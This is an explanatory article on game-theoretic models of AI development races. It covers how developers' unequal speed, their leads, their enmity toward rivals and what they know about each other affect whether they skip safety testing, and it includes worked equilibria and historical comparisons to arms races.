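# Race models with developers of unequal speed, and when they predict that safety testing is skipped

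## What does a race model of AI development assume?

A race model of AI development uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It assumes that several developers, which can be companies, laboratories or states, compete to be first with a powerful AI system, and that each can go faster by doing less safety work. Economists and AI researchers use these models to work out when competition would lead a developer to skip tests that it would run if it had no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described teams that skimp on precautions to finish first, and new models were still appearing in the autumn of 2026.

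Many of the models treat the developers as identical, which simplifies the algebra. In practice, one developer may own more chips and another may have started two years earlier. These differences affect safety because a developer with a large lead might spend a few months on testing and still win, whereas a developer in a close race could lose the whole prize through the same delay.

### The parts that the models share

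Each developer has a capability, meaning how fast it would advance if it did no safety work, given its staff, knowledge and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models). *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead uses "capability" to mean the total progress a firm has already made. Each developer also chooses a safety level, from 0 (no safety work) to 1 (all that is needed to avoid disaster). Some models allow any value in between, while others allow only "safe" or "unsafe".

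Race models assume that most of the prize goes to the winner. In the two-player model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a safe winner receives 1 and a safe loser receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0, in which case neither player has a reason to hurry.

The last part is disaster, in which unsafe AI destroys value, and in most of the models everyone loses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. An exception is *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where a company that cuts corners risks only its own earnings. The models usually don't count harm to people outside the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that did count such harm would hold back more readily.

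### Nash equilibrium in a race of two

In the two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, each company chooses Safe or Unsafe in every round. Each earns 1.0 if both choose Safe and 2.0 if both choose Unsafe. If only one chooses Unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. The formula in *To regulate or not* (2019), which divides a fixed benefit among developers in proportion to their speed, gives the same payoffs when the benefit is 4, the safety cost is 1 and the unsafe speed is 1.5 times the safe one.

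In each round, a company earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. But at the end of the race, each company faces a risk of losing everything, which grows with the number of times it chose Unsafe. To see how this risk changes the game, consider a race with one round and no final prize, in which choosing Unsafe carries a 55% chance of losing everything. One company's expected payoffs are as follows, and the rival's mirror them.

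| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Unsafe | 1.08 (2.40 before the risk) | 0.90 (2.00 before the risk) |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing only its own choice. Here, both companies choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium, because a company that switched to Safe alone would fall from 0.90 to 0.60. Both choosing Safe is not an equilibrium, because either company could rise from 1.00 to 1.08 by switching to Unsafe. Yet each company would have more if both chose Safe (1.00) than if both chose Unsafe (0.90).

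The result depends on the risk. At 65%, a company that plays Unsafe earns 0.84 against a Safe rival and 0.70 against an Unsafe one, so the game has two equilibria, one with both companies safe and one with both unsafe. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 70%, only the safe equilibrium remains. Below 50%, both companies earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so an agreement to test would lower their own payoffs.

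### The decision to skip a test

The models differ a good deal in form, but in each one a developer skips a safety test when the expected gain from skipping it exceeds the expected loss. The expected gain is the increase in the developer's chance of winning multiplied by the value that winning adds, and the expected loss is the increase in the chance of disaster multiplied by what the developer stands to lose.

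The payoffs of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allow a precise version. Set the payoff in a disaster at 0. Let P be the developer's chance of winning if it runs the test, g the amount by which skipping raises that chance, and d the chance of disaster that skipping adds. Suppose also that the disaster can strike whoever wins, and that with the test there is none. Running the test is worth 1 − W + PW. Skipping it is worth (1 − d) × (1 − W + (P + g)W). The developer therefore skips when

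gW > d × (1 − W + (P + g)W).

The left side is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the added value of winning. The right side is the increase in the chance of disaster multiplied by the total value the developer could expect without a disaster.

The risk threshold is the largest d at which a developer still gains by skipping the test. Suppose two developers are equally fast, so that P is 50%, and skipping the test adds 10 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. If the loser gets nothing, the risk threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. If the loser gets half of what the winner gets, the threshold drops to about 6%.

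The lead is the gap between the first developer and the second, in capability or in arrival time. The lead threshold is the smallest lead at which the front-runner does all its safety work. This threshold exists only if extra speed is worth less to a developer that is already far ahead, so that g shrinks as the lead grows and eventually no longer outweighs the risk. Whether g shrinks in this way depends on where the lead comes from and how speed affects the chance of winning.

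### Where unequal speed comes from

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compared patent races to a running race. A runner may give up because he starts behind, because his rival is a better runner, or because his rival is especially keen to win. The last reason depends on how much the rival values the prize. The first two are separate sources of speed, and models of AI races add another.

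Endowment is a developer's compute and staff. A developer with more of them moves faster every month, so it keeps pulling away. Position is a lead the developer has already built, which gives it a fixed head start but no further advantage. Choice is the speed a developer gains by skipping tests. The models assume that skipping tests makes a developer faster, but this assumption is open to challenge.

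Papers that describe developers as "heterogeneous" often cover only one of these sources of unequal speed, or none. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the network of who competes with whom varies. Safe developers move at speed 1 and unsafe ones all move at the same higher speed, so speed differs only by choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keeps the race itself symmetric and applies "heterogeneous" to the risk of misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), which differs when the players invest unequally in safety research. Fudenberg and Koh combine position with choice, since one firm can be ahead and each sets its own pace, but both have the same top speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also combines a front-runner's advantage with the choice to race, but it represents the advantage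 with a single number that could stand for a head start or for better resources. A result about one source of speed need not hold for another, so a finding that "the faster developer" is safer means little unless the source is known.

### From speed to the chance of winning

A contest function is the formula that turns developers' speeds or arrival dates into their chances of winning the prize. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, reviews the common ones.

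Under the harshest rule, the fastest developer always wins, so a developer at speed 11 is certain to beat one at speed 10. If the slower developer can reach 12 by skipping tests while the other stays at 11, its chance of winning rises from 0 to 100%. A lead therefore gives no protection if the rival can overcome it by skipping tests. If the rival can't, neither developer has any reason to skip them.

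A gentler rule makes each developer's chance of winning proportional to its speed. With speeds of 11 and 10, the faster developer wins with probability 11 ÷ 21, about 52%. If the slower one accelerates to 12, its chance rises only from 48% to 52%. A more general version raises both speeds to some power before comparing them. That power measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in speed raises the chance of winning. With a power of 10, speeds of 11 and 10 give the faster developer a 72% chance. As Jia and colleagues explain, a power near zero turns the contest into a lottery that ignores speed, and an unlimited power restores the rule that the fastest always wins.

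Under the logit form, a developer's chance of winning depends only on how far ahead of or behind its rivals it is, and each month of head start multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a factor of about 1.08 a month, or 2.5 over a year. A laboratory one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals then has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. Gan chose the factor so that the laboratories in the model would put half of their compute into capability research. That share is itself an assumption, and none of these figures come from market data.

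The logit form makes it easy to compute a lead threshold. Suppose there are two developers, the loser gets nothing, the tests take three months, and Gan's factor applies. For a developer level with its rival, skipping the tests raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, which gives a risk threshold of 10%. With a one-year lead, the chance rises from 71% to 75%, and the risk threshold is just under 6%. With a two-year lead, the threshold is below 3%. If an untested system adds a 5% chance of disaster, the lead threshold is about 15 months, and a front-runner runs the tests only if its lead is longer than that. This calculation holds the rival's conduct fixed and treats the tests as a single package, whereas a full model solves for both developers at once.

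*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also uses a logit form. A player that races while its rival pauses improves its odds as much as if its lead had grown by 1 − s, where s is the safety level it keeps while racing. The paper sets s at 0.85, so racing is worth an extra lead of 0.15 on the model's scale of capability. Cutting safety therefore multiplies a front-runner's odds by the same factor as a laggard's, which is an assumption about technology rather than a result derived from the model.

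### Patent races, and what AI adds to them

Most of these assumptions come from the economics of patents. Vickers describes the model in Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), in which each firm chooses its research effort once, at the start. Discovery then comes at random, and a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all firms' total effort. Past effort does not affect the current chance of discovery, so no firm can get ahead. Vickers therefore held that such models are not, strictly speaking, models of races.

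*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which firms accumulate experience. It assumes that research is profitable for one firm alone but not for two that both persist to the end, and that a firm that starts later can never overtake the leader in experience. Under these assumptions, even the slightest head start makes the follower drop out at once, a result called pre-emption. This is because, if both firms continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point at which staying in is worthwhile even against a rival that never quits. The follower would still be making a loss at that point and would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to start.

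The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues restored competition in one version of the model by splitting research into two stages, so that a lagging firm might reach the second stage first. In another version, they did so by letting firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In some of these versions, firms that are nearly even compete hard, while a firm that has fallen far behind gives up.

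*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that laggards are similarly discouraged in a race without chance, where the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone. Who wins depends on how much each firm values the prize, how impatient and efficient it is, and how far it is from the finish, so a firm can be "far enough ahead" without being much closer to it. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added chance and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap closes. But in a laboratory test of the 1987 model with human subjects, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind.

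In a patent race, a firm that falls behind quits because research costs money that it does not expect to recover. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so a firm in their model saves nothing on research by stopping. We therefore can't assume from patent races that a lagging AI developer would quit and leave the leader free to test without hurry.

In their model, the risk of disaster restrains each firm, and all rivals share that risk, which is absent from patent races. A developer that runs every test can still lose everything if a rival skips tests, and the rival ignores that loss when it decides to skip them. Gan quantifies this in a scenario where three laboratories choose how fast to develop while their safety effort stays fixed. The scenario measures risk as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of disaster when that probability is small. Under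 a rule that applied to all three laboratories, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory would delay only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring rivals' losses, and 7.5 from competing for the prize. The last figure depends largely on how Gan fitted the model, and would change with a different assumed research share.

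A shared hazard can also discourage rivals from racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to always race at full speed, because each would rather pause than add to a risk that could end its own profits.

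## How large a lead does the front-runner need before it tests in full?

In the model Armstrong and colleagues published in *AI & Society* in 2016, a front-runner does all its safety work only if its lead is at least as large as the runner-up's enmity. Enmity measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a developer, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Several later models extend this model.

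### The set-up

Each developer receives a random capability, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the highest score always wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' levels, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 causes a disaster 40% of the time.

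Each developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus enmity if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, notes that the disaster need not be the end of humanity, since an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every developer with nothing.

A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, so testing in full lowers the score as much as losing 1 unit of capability would. A capability lead of 0.3 therefore offsets 30% of that reduction. When the maximum possible capability is large, the gaps between developers tend to be large too, and skipping tests seldom changes who wins. If the maximum is close to 0, skipping tests decides the race, and in the only equilibrium nobody does any safety work.

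Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, in which developers know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or not even their own. The first case is the simplest to reason about.

### Why the lead must match enmity

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and tries to do all its safety work, which means a safety level of 1. The runner-up can then get a higher score and win by choosing any safety level below 0.7. At just under 0.7, it would have almost a 70% chance of a safe victory, for an expected payoff of almost 0.7. If enmity is 0.5, its payoff from letting the leader win is only 0.5. The runner-up therefore prefers to cut safety and win, so the leader can't keep its safety level at 1.

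The general case works in the same way. Let s be the leader's safety level, L its lead and e enmity. To win, the runner-up needs a safety level below s − L, so winning is worth at most a shade less than s − L. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains by undercutting when

s − L > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > L ÷ e.

The leader is therefore secure as long as its safety level is no higher than its lead, L, divided by enmity, e. Going lower would add risk without helping it win, so it chooses a safety level of L ÷ e, or 1 if L ÷ e is greater than 1. For a lead of 0.3, this gives the following results.

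| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Runner-up's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% |

The leader tests in full once its lead equals enmity, because L ÷ e then reaches 1. The leader always wins in this solution, but the runner-up still determines how safe the winner is. In the middle row, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, but losing to a leader at 0.6 is also worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by winning.

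Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, see a similar pattern in earlier races between states. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind, sped up its own low-priority programme, and launched a satellite in January 1958. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, could build nuclear weapons but choose not to race against nuclear powers whose lead is public and large. North Korea, where enmity is higher, does pursue them. These cases illustrate the rule but do not test it. States that stay out of the nuclear race also receive technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoid retaliation, which could explain their restraint without any race model.

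### More developers, smaller leads

With public capabilities, adding developers doesn't change the lead threshold, but it makes the leader less likely to reach it. If n developers draw capabilities at random between 0 and the maximum, their values divide that range into n + 1 gaps with the same average length. The lead is the gap between the top two developers, so it averages the maximum divided by n + 1. With a maximum of 1, the average lead is 0.33 for two developers and 0.09 for ten.

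If the maximum, μ, is no greater than enmity, e, the winner's average safety level is the average lead divided by e, and the average risk of disaster is 1 − μ ÷ (e(n + 1)). If μ exceeds e, some leads are larger than the leader needs to test in full, and the risk is higher than this formula gives by (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (e(n + 1)μⁿ). The table applies both formulas with μ = 1.

| Developers | Average lead | Chance that the lead is at least 0.5 | Average risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Average risk of disaster, enmity 1 |
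|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 25% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 13% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 3% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 91% |

For a given number of developers, the risk depends only on the ratio of maximum capability to enmity. Halving enmity therefore reduces risk exactly as much as doubling the maximum, and with it the spread of capabilities. The absolute percentages mean little, because nobody knows the maximum for real AI developers.

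The result on the number of developers is also an average, and a particular newcomer may do no harm. If a third developer joins two others and is the slowest, the lead and the leader's safety level stay the same. If it comes second, the lead shrinks. If it comes first, the new lead is its distance from the old leader, which may be larger or smaller than the previous lead. These three cases are equally likely when all three developers draw their capabilities from the same range. A regulator that knew the developers' capabilities would therefore worry much more about an entrant close to the front than about one far behind.

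Each newcomer in this model brings its own capability and takes nothing from the others, so the model doesn't address how to divide a fixed amount of resources. On that question, Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

### A range of equilibria

Armstrong and colleagues give one solution for public capabilities, but when enmity is below 1, their payoffs allow many others, all more dangerous. Suppose again that the lead is 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and the leader wins ties. In the published solution, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the runner-up chooses 0.3. In another solution, the leader chooses 0.4 and the runner-up chooses 0.1.

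The leader can't gain by changing its safety level. If it raised the level, it would lose to a runner-up with a safety level of 0.1, an outcome worth only 0.05 to it, compared with 0.4 now. If it lowered the level, it would still win, but with more risk. The runner-up can't gain either. Losing is worth 0.2 to it, and to win it would need a safety level below 0.1, which would make winning worth less than 0.1. These choices are therefore also a Nash equilibrium, with a 60% chance of disaster instead of 40%.

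The same check works for any safety level for the leader from the lead (0.3) up to the lead divided by enmity (0.6), as long as the runner-up's level is lower by exactly the lead. The runner-up can't go below 0, so the leader never has to go below 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the two ends of the range are equal and only the published solution remains.

The same pattern appears in price competition between two sellers with unequal costs. A higher price earns more on each sale but lets the rival take the customers, just as a higher safety level makes winning worth more but harder. *Bertrand without fudge* notes that any price above the lower cost and up to the higher one can be an equilibrium. The usual textbook answer is the top of that range, where the lowest-cost firm serves the entire market "at a price equal to the next-to-lowest marginal cost", as the economist Kartik puts it.

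There are good reasons to pick the top of the range in the race as well. A runner-up that chooses 0.1 could choose 0.3 instead and never do worse:

- If the leader is at 0.4 or below, the runner-up loses either way.
- If the leader is above 0.4 and no higher than 0.6, the runner-up wins at 0.1 and gets 0.1. At 0.3 it would lose and get between 0.2 and 0.3.
- If the leader is above 0.6, the runner-up wins either way, and winning at 0.3 is worth more.

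*Bertrand without fudge* uses a similar argument to rule out the lower prices. Strictly, the runner-up would do even better just above 0.3, but if it picks at random from a narrow enough band there, the leader's best choice is still 0.6.

Adding luck to the contest gives another reason to choose the published solution. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the race then has a single equilibrium in which neither side randomises. As luck shrinks towards zero, that equilibrium approaches the published solution. Both developers also prefer it, because the leader's payoff is its own safety level and the runner-up's is a fixed share of that level.

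These arguments assume a runner-up that thinks carefully about choices that will probably never affect its payoff. A reckless runner-up could keep the leader below full safety even when the lead exceeds enmity. A lead equal to enmity is therefore enough for full safety in the safest equilibrium, but only a lead of 1 guarantees it in every equilibrium, because the leader can then do all its safety work and still beat a rival that does none.

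### Which assumptions move the threshold

The assumption that the highest score always wins matters most when developers are close. If two developers are exactly level, the published rule sets safety to 0 and makes disaster certain, even if enmity is only 0.01. Each would gain by choosing slightly less safety than the other, because a tiny cut would turn a tie into a certain win.

Adding a little luck to the contest removes this extreme result. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the logit form of the contest and vary its decisiveness. Solving their payoffs for two equally capable developers gives a safety level of 2 ÷ (decisiveness × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, both do all their safety work at any decisiveness up to 4, so neither needs a lead to test in full. Even at a decisiveness of 4, luck plays only a small part, since a developer that skipped all safety work would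 beat an equally capable but fully safe rival with odds of about 55 to 1.

At higher decisiveness, the front-runner again needs a minimum lead before it tests in full. With the same payoffs and an enmity of 0.5, that lead is about 0.34 when decisiveness is 5, 0.56 when it is 10 and 0.58 when it is 20, and it falls back towards 0.5 as decisiveness rises further. The rule that the lead must match enmity is therefore a fair approximation for very decisive races, but it greatly overestimates the lead needed in less decisive ones.

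The model also gives every developer the same enmity, but the threshold depends only on the enmity of those behind, because the leader wants to win whatever its own enmity is. If enmities differ, each rival limits the leader's safety to the rival's distance behind the leader divided by its enmity towards the leader, and the lowest limit applies. A runner-up 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.3 would allow full safety, but a third developer 0.5 behind with an enmity of 1 would hold the leader to 0.5. Reassuring rivals about what the leader would do after winning could therefore make the leader safer, but changing the leader's view of its rivals would not.

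The more developers fear disaster, the lower their enmity and the smaller the lead the front-runner needs before it tests in full. Armstrong and colleagues' model already covers disasters that are worse than a safe victory is good, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents this as a departure from it. If W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of disaster, rescaling the later paper's payoffs so that disaster is worth 0 gives the original payoffs, with an enmity of W ÷ (1 + C). When the winner takes everything, enmity is 0.5 if a disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 0.2 if it is four times as bad.

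The result changes because the players in that paper, which are states, can only pause (a safety level of 1) or race (a safety level of 0.85). A runner-up can then gain at most 0.15 by cutting safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 10, the front-runner pauses once its lead reaches about 0.22, compared with 0.56 when the runner-up can cut safety as much as it likes. The runner-up still races at that point and wins about a third of the time, so there is a 5% chance of disaster even though the front-runner does all its safety work.

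Another assumption is that each equal increase in safety reduces capability by the same amount. The runner-up compares losing to a fully safe leader, worth 1 − e, with winning at a reduced safety level, so it gains nothing by cutting safety below 1 − e. The lead therefore only has to cover the capability given up in going from a safety level of 1 − e to 1. Suppose that full safety takes ten months of work and enmity (e) is 0.5. If every month removes the same amount of risk, the leader needs a lead of five months. If removing the second half of the risk takes eight of the ten months, it needs a lead of eight. When the last steps of safety work are the slowest, the leader needs a longer lead than the simple rule suggests.

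Developers in the model choose once, simultaneously. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this could represent a gradual process in which each team cuts safety a little in response to the others. If the leader instead had to commit first, it would choose the highest safety level that the runner-up would not undercut, which gives the same threshold and removes the more dangerous equilibria. If the runner-up committed first, any lead would be enough for the leader to test in full when enmity is below 1. The runner-up would choose a high safety level because it expects to lose and benefits from a safer winner. But once the leader had moved to full safety, a runner-up with an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3 would want to break its promise, so the leader would need a way to verify that the promise was kept. Fudenberg and Koh let developers revise their choices during the race, as does *Safety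 Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy technologies before learning how to reduce the risks.

The losers' tests may be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the space race, in which a US satellite test failed in December 1957 before the country succeeded. In their model, the winner's safety level determines between half and all of overall safety, and the loser's determines the rest. In their simulations with public capabilities, the risk of disaster rises as the loser's share grows. A developer that cuts corners and wins still benefits from the loser's safety work, so its own cuts harm it less.

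If the highest score wins for certain and the leader is fully safe, a runner-up that undercuts the leader lowers overall safety by only the winner's share times the lead. The lead threshold therefore becomes enmity divided by the winner's share, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.3 when only the winner's safety counts to 0.6 when both developers' safety counts equally.

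## Is the race safer when developers do not know each other's speed?

A front-runner can match its safety level to its lead only if it knows how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model for developers that know only their own capability and for developers that know no one's, including their own. In most of their examples, the race is safer when developers know less. They call this an information hazard, meaning that true information can do harm.

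### When nobody knows any capability

As before, capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and the highest score (capability minus safety level) wins. Developers that know nothing have no reason to behave differently, so all n choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose that one developer cuts its safety level by a small amount, c. The cut changes the winner only if the developer was behind its best rival by less than c, which happens with probability c ÷ μ. Winning in place of a safe rival is worth es, where e is enmity, so the expected gain is esc ÷ μ. The cut also adds c to the chance of disaster whenever the developer wins, which costs it c ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance when

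s = μ ÷ (en), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

With two developers, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, both do all their safety work. If one cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 55%. But only 90% of its wins would be safe, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.49. With five developers, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. All five choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

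Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption that a developer doesn't know its own capability. They argue that AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. This was easier to believe in 2013 than it is now, when laboratories constantly measure their models' progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the case in which developers don't know their own capability as a lower bound on what real competitors know.

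### When each developer knows only its own

A developer that knows its own capability, x, can choose its safety level based on x. Suppose every developer does safety work equal to a fixed fraction, f, of its capability, so that its score is (1 − f)x. If one developer then cuts its safety level by c, it scores as much as a developer with c ÷ (1 − f) more capability, and it overtakes any rival whose capability lead is smaller than that.

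If P is the developer's chance of winning, the cut raises it by P(n − 1)c ÷ ((1 − f)x). The rivals it overtakes have about the same safety level as its own, fx, so each extra win is worth efx. The cut costs Pc in added risk. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives f = 1 ÷ (1 + e(n − 1)), and therefore

s = x ÷ (1 + e(n − 1)), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

A developer tests in full only if its capability is at least 1 plus the product of enmity and the number of rivals. With an enmity of 1, this threshold is 2 in a race between two developers and 5 in a race between five.

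To check the rule, take two developers, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. A developer with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins half the time, for a payoff of 0.25. At a level of 0.6 it would win 40% of the time, and at 0.4 it would win 60% of the time. Either change would lower its payoff to 0.24, so it stays at 0.5.

The table compares the average risk of disaster in the three cases.

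| Developers | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

### Why ignorance is safer in this model

A developer that does not know any capabilities, including its own, weighs a safety cut against an average chance of winning. Once developers know their own capabilities, the weak ones realise that they seldom win, so they have little to lose by cutting safety. Stronger developers then cut safety too, because the weak ones are closer behind. In the example with two developers, capabilities range from 0 to 2, but scores range only from 0 to 1, because stronger developers do more safety work. A small cut therefore raises a developer's chance of overtaking its rival by twice as much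 as it would if both had the same safety level.

When capabilities are public, even a very capable developer cuts safety if it sees a rival just behind. If it knew only its own capability, it could assume that it was probably well ahead, and it would test. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the winner in the private case is risky only if every developer is weak, while in the public case it takes only two developers close together at the front. When capabilities vary widely, it is much rarer for every developer to be weak, which is why the risk in the third row of the table is 1% in the private case and 10% in the public case.

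Extra developers can make the race safer when capabilities are private. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because at least one of the five is very likely to be strong enough to test. With a maximum of 2, the same change raises the risk from 19% to 44%. When capabilities are public, extra developers always raise the average risk.

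### The reversal at low enmity

In the last row of the table, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. When they are public, the lead that a front-runner needs before it tests in full falls towards 0 as enmity falls. But a developer that knows only its own capability needs a capability of at least 1, however low enmity is. With less than that, doing all its safety work would make its score negative, and it would lose even to the weakest possible rival, which does no safety work.

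At an enmity of 0.01 and a maximum capability of 0.5, two developers face a 67% risk of disaster when capabilities are private and a 2% risk when they are public. Although the developers barely mind who wins, in the private case neither can do more safety work without losing the race to a less careful rival.

Under these formulas, if the maximum capability is no greater than enmity, the race is safer when capabilities are public for any enmity below 1, and equally risky either way at an enmity of 1. With two developers and an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer with private capabilities only when the maximum capability exceeds about 1.67.

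The reversal also requires developers to settle on the safest of the several equilibria that exist when capabilities are public. In the most dangerous equilibrium, the leader's safety level equals its lead, rather than its lead divided by enmity. The public risk in the last row would then be 83%, above the 78% for private capabilities. When nobody knows any capability, developers don't have to choose between equilibria, and the risk is only 50%.

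### What luck changes

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay from 2018, attributes the danger in models like this one to a sudden jump in the payoffs, where a tiny cut in safety turns defeat into certain victory. Uncertainty about a rival's capability removes this jump, because a small cut then raises the chance of winning only slightly. Luck has the same effect, so a race that involves luck may not need secrecy to be safe.

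Emery-Xu and colleagues test this with their two-developer model, in which the difference between the two scores, multiplied by decisiveness, sets the odds of winning. They solve it separately for each state of knowledge:

- When nobody knows any capability, both developers choose μ ÷ (2eD), up to a maximum of 1. D measures how far capability, rather than luck, decides the race. It is 1 when there is no luck and shrinks as luck grows, so luck makes both developers safer.
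- When each knows only its own, the safety level rises with capability, as in the original model. The published formula replaces a rival's capability with its capability plus a random term for luck.
- When everyone knows all capabilities, each developer's best choice depends on the other's, which gives two equations. These have no exact solution except at unlimited decisiveness, so Emery-Xu and colleagues solve them by computer.

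Their main example has an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. When nobody knows any developer's capability, the risk is 20% if luck plays no part, about 5% at a decisiveness of 6, and zero below a decisiveness of about 4.8. They prove that the risk in this case is never higher than when each developer knows only its own capability, which agrees with the 2013 result on this point.

They disagree with it about the other two cases. In their example, public capabilities are riskier than private ones when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is lower. They attribute this to how developers respond to luck. Two developers that know they are level have a strong reason to cut safety only if a small cut is likely to decide the race, so both become much safer as luck matters more. Developers that know only their own capability respond less, because weak ones still expect to be behind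 and keep taking risks.

The crossover at a decisiveness of 6 depends on the formula for private capabilities, which appears to overstate the risk. The formula calculates the chance of winning from capability and luck but ignores the difference between the two developers' safety levels. That difference brings their scores closer together and gives luck more influence. The omission doesn't matter when there is no luck, because the more capable developer wins either way. But at a decisiveness of 6, a developer of average capability would gain by raising its safety level above the 0.45 the formula assigns it, so the formula doesn't describe an equilibrium.

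The formula gives a risk of about 43% at that point, against 44% for public capabilities. Solving the developers' payoffs numerically, with both safety levels included, gives about 34% for private capabilities. At a decisiveness of 4, the same calculation gives 23% for private and 31% for public. So private capabilities are still safer in this example, even where Emery-Xu and colleagues find the opposite.

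The more general point, that luck makes a race safer, doesn't depend on the private formula. At a decisiveness of 2, the risk with public capabilities is only about 4%, so secrecy can't reduce it by much. The original model already shows that public capabilities can still be safer when enmity is low. But the example doesn't establish that moderate luck is enough to make them safer when enmity is high.

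### Secrecy in past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Believing it was behind, the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might have been avoided if the Soviet leaders had credibly disclosed their capabilities.

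South Africa is cited as an example of secrecy that kept a race from starting. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were, and the program didn't prompt them to build their own weapons.

Neither case tests the models. Missile counts show how fast a state was building, not whether it skipped safety work. The American mistake also came partly from a false boast, whereas developers in the models never receive false information. The models fix in advance what each developer knows, but real developers choose what to reveal and have reason to advertise a large lead and hide a small one.

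The development of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It increased its spending sharply and published less. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end. But the war also increased enmity in these years, which alone would have made scientists more secretive and governments more willing to take risks.

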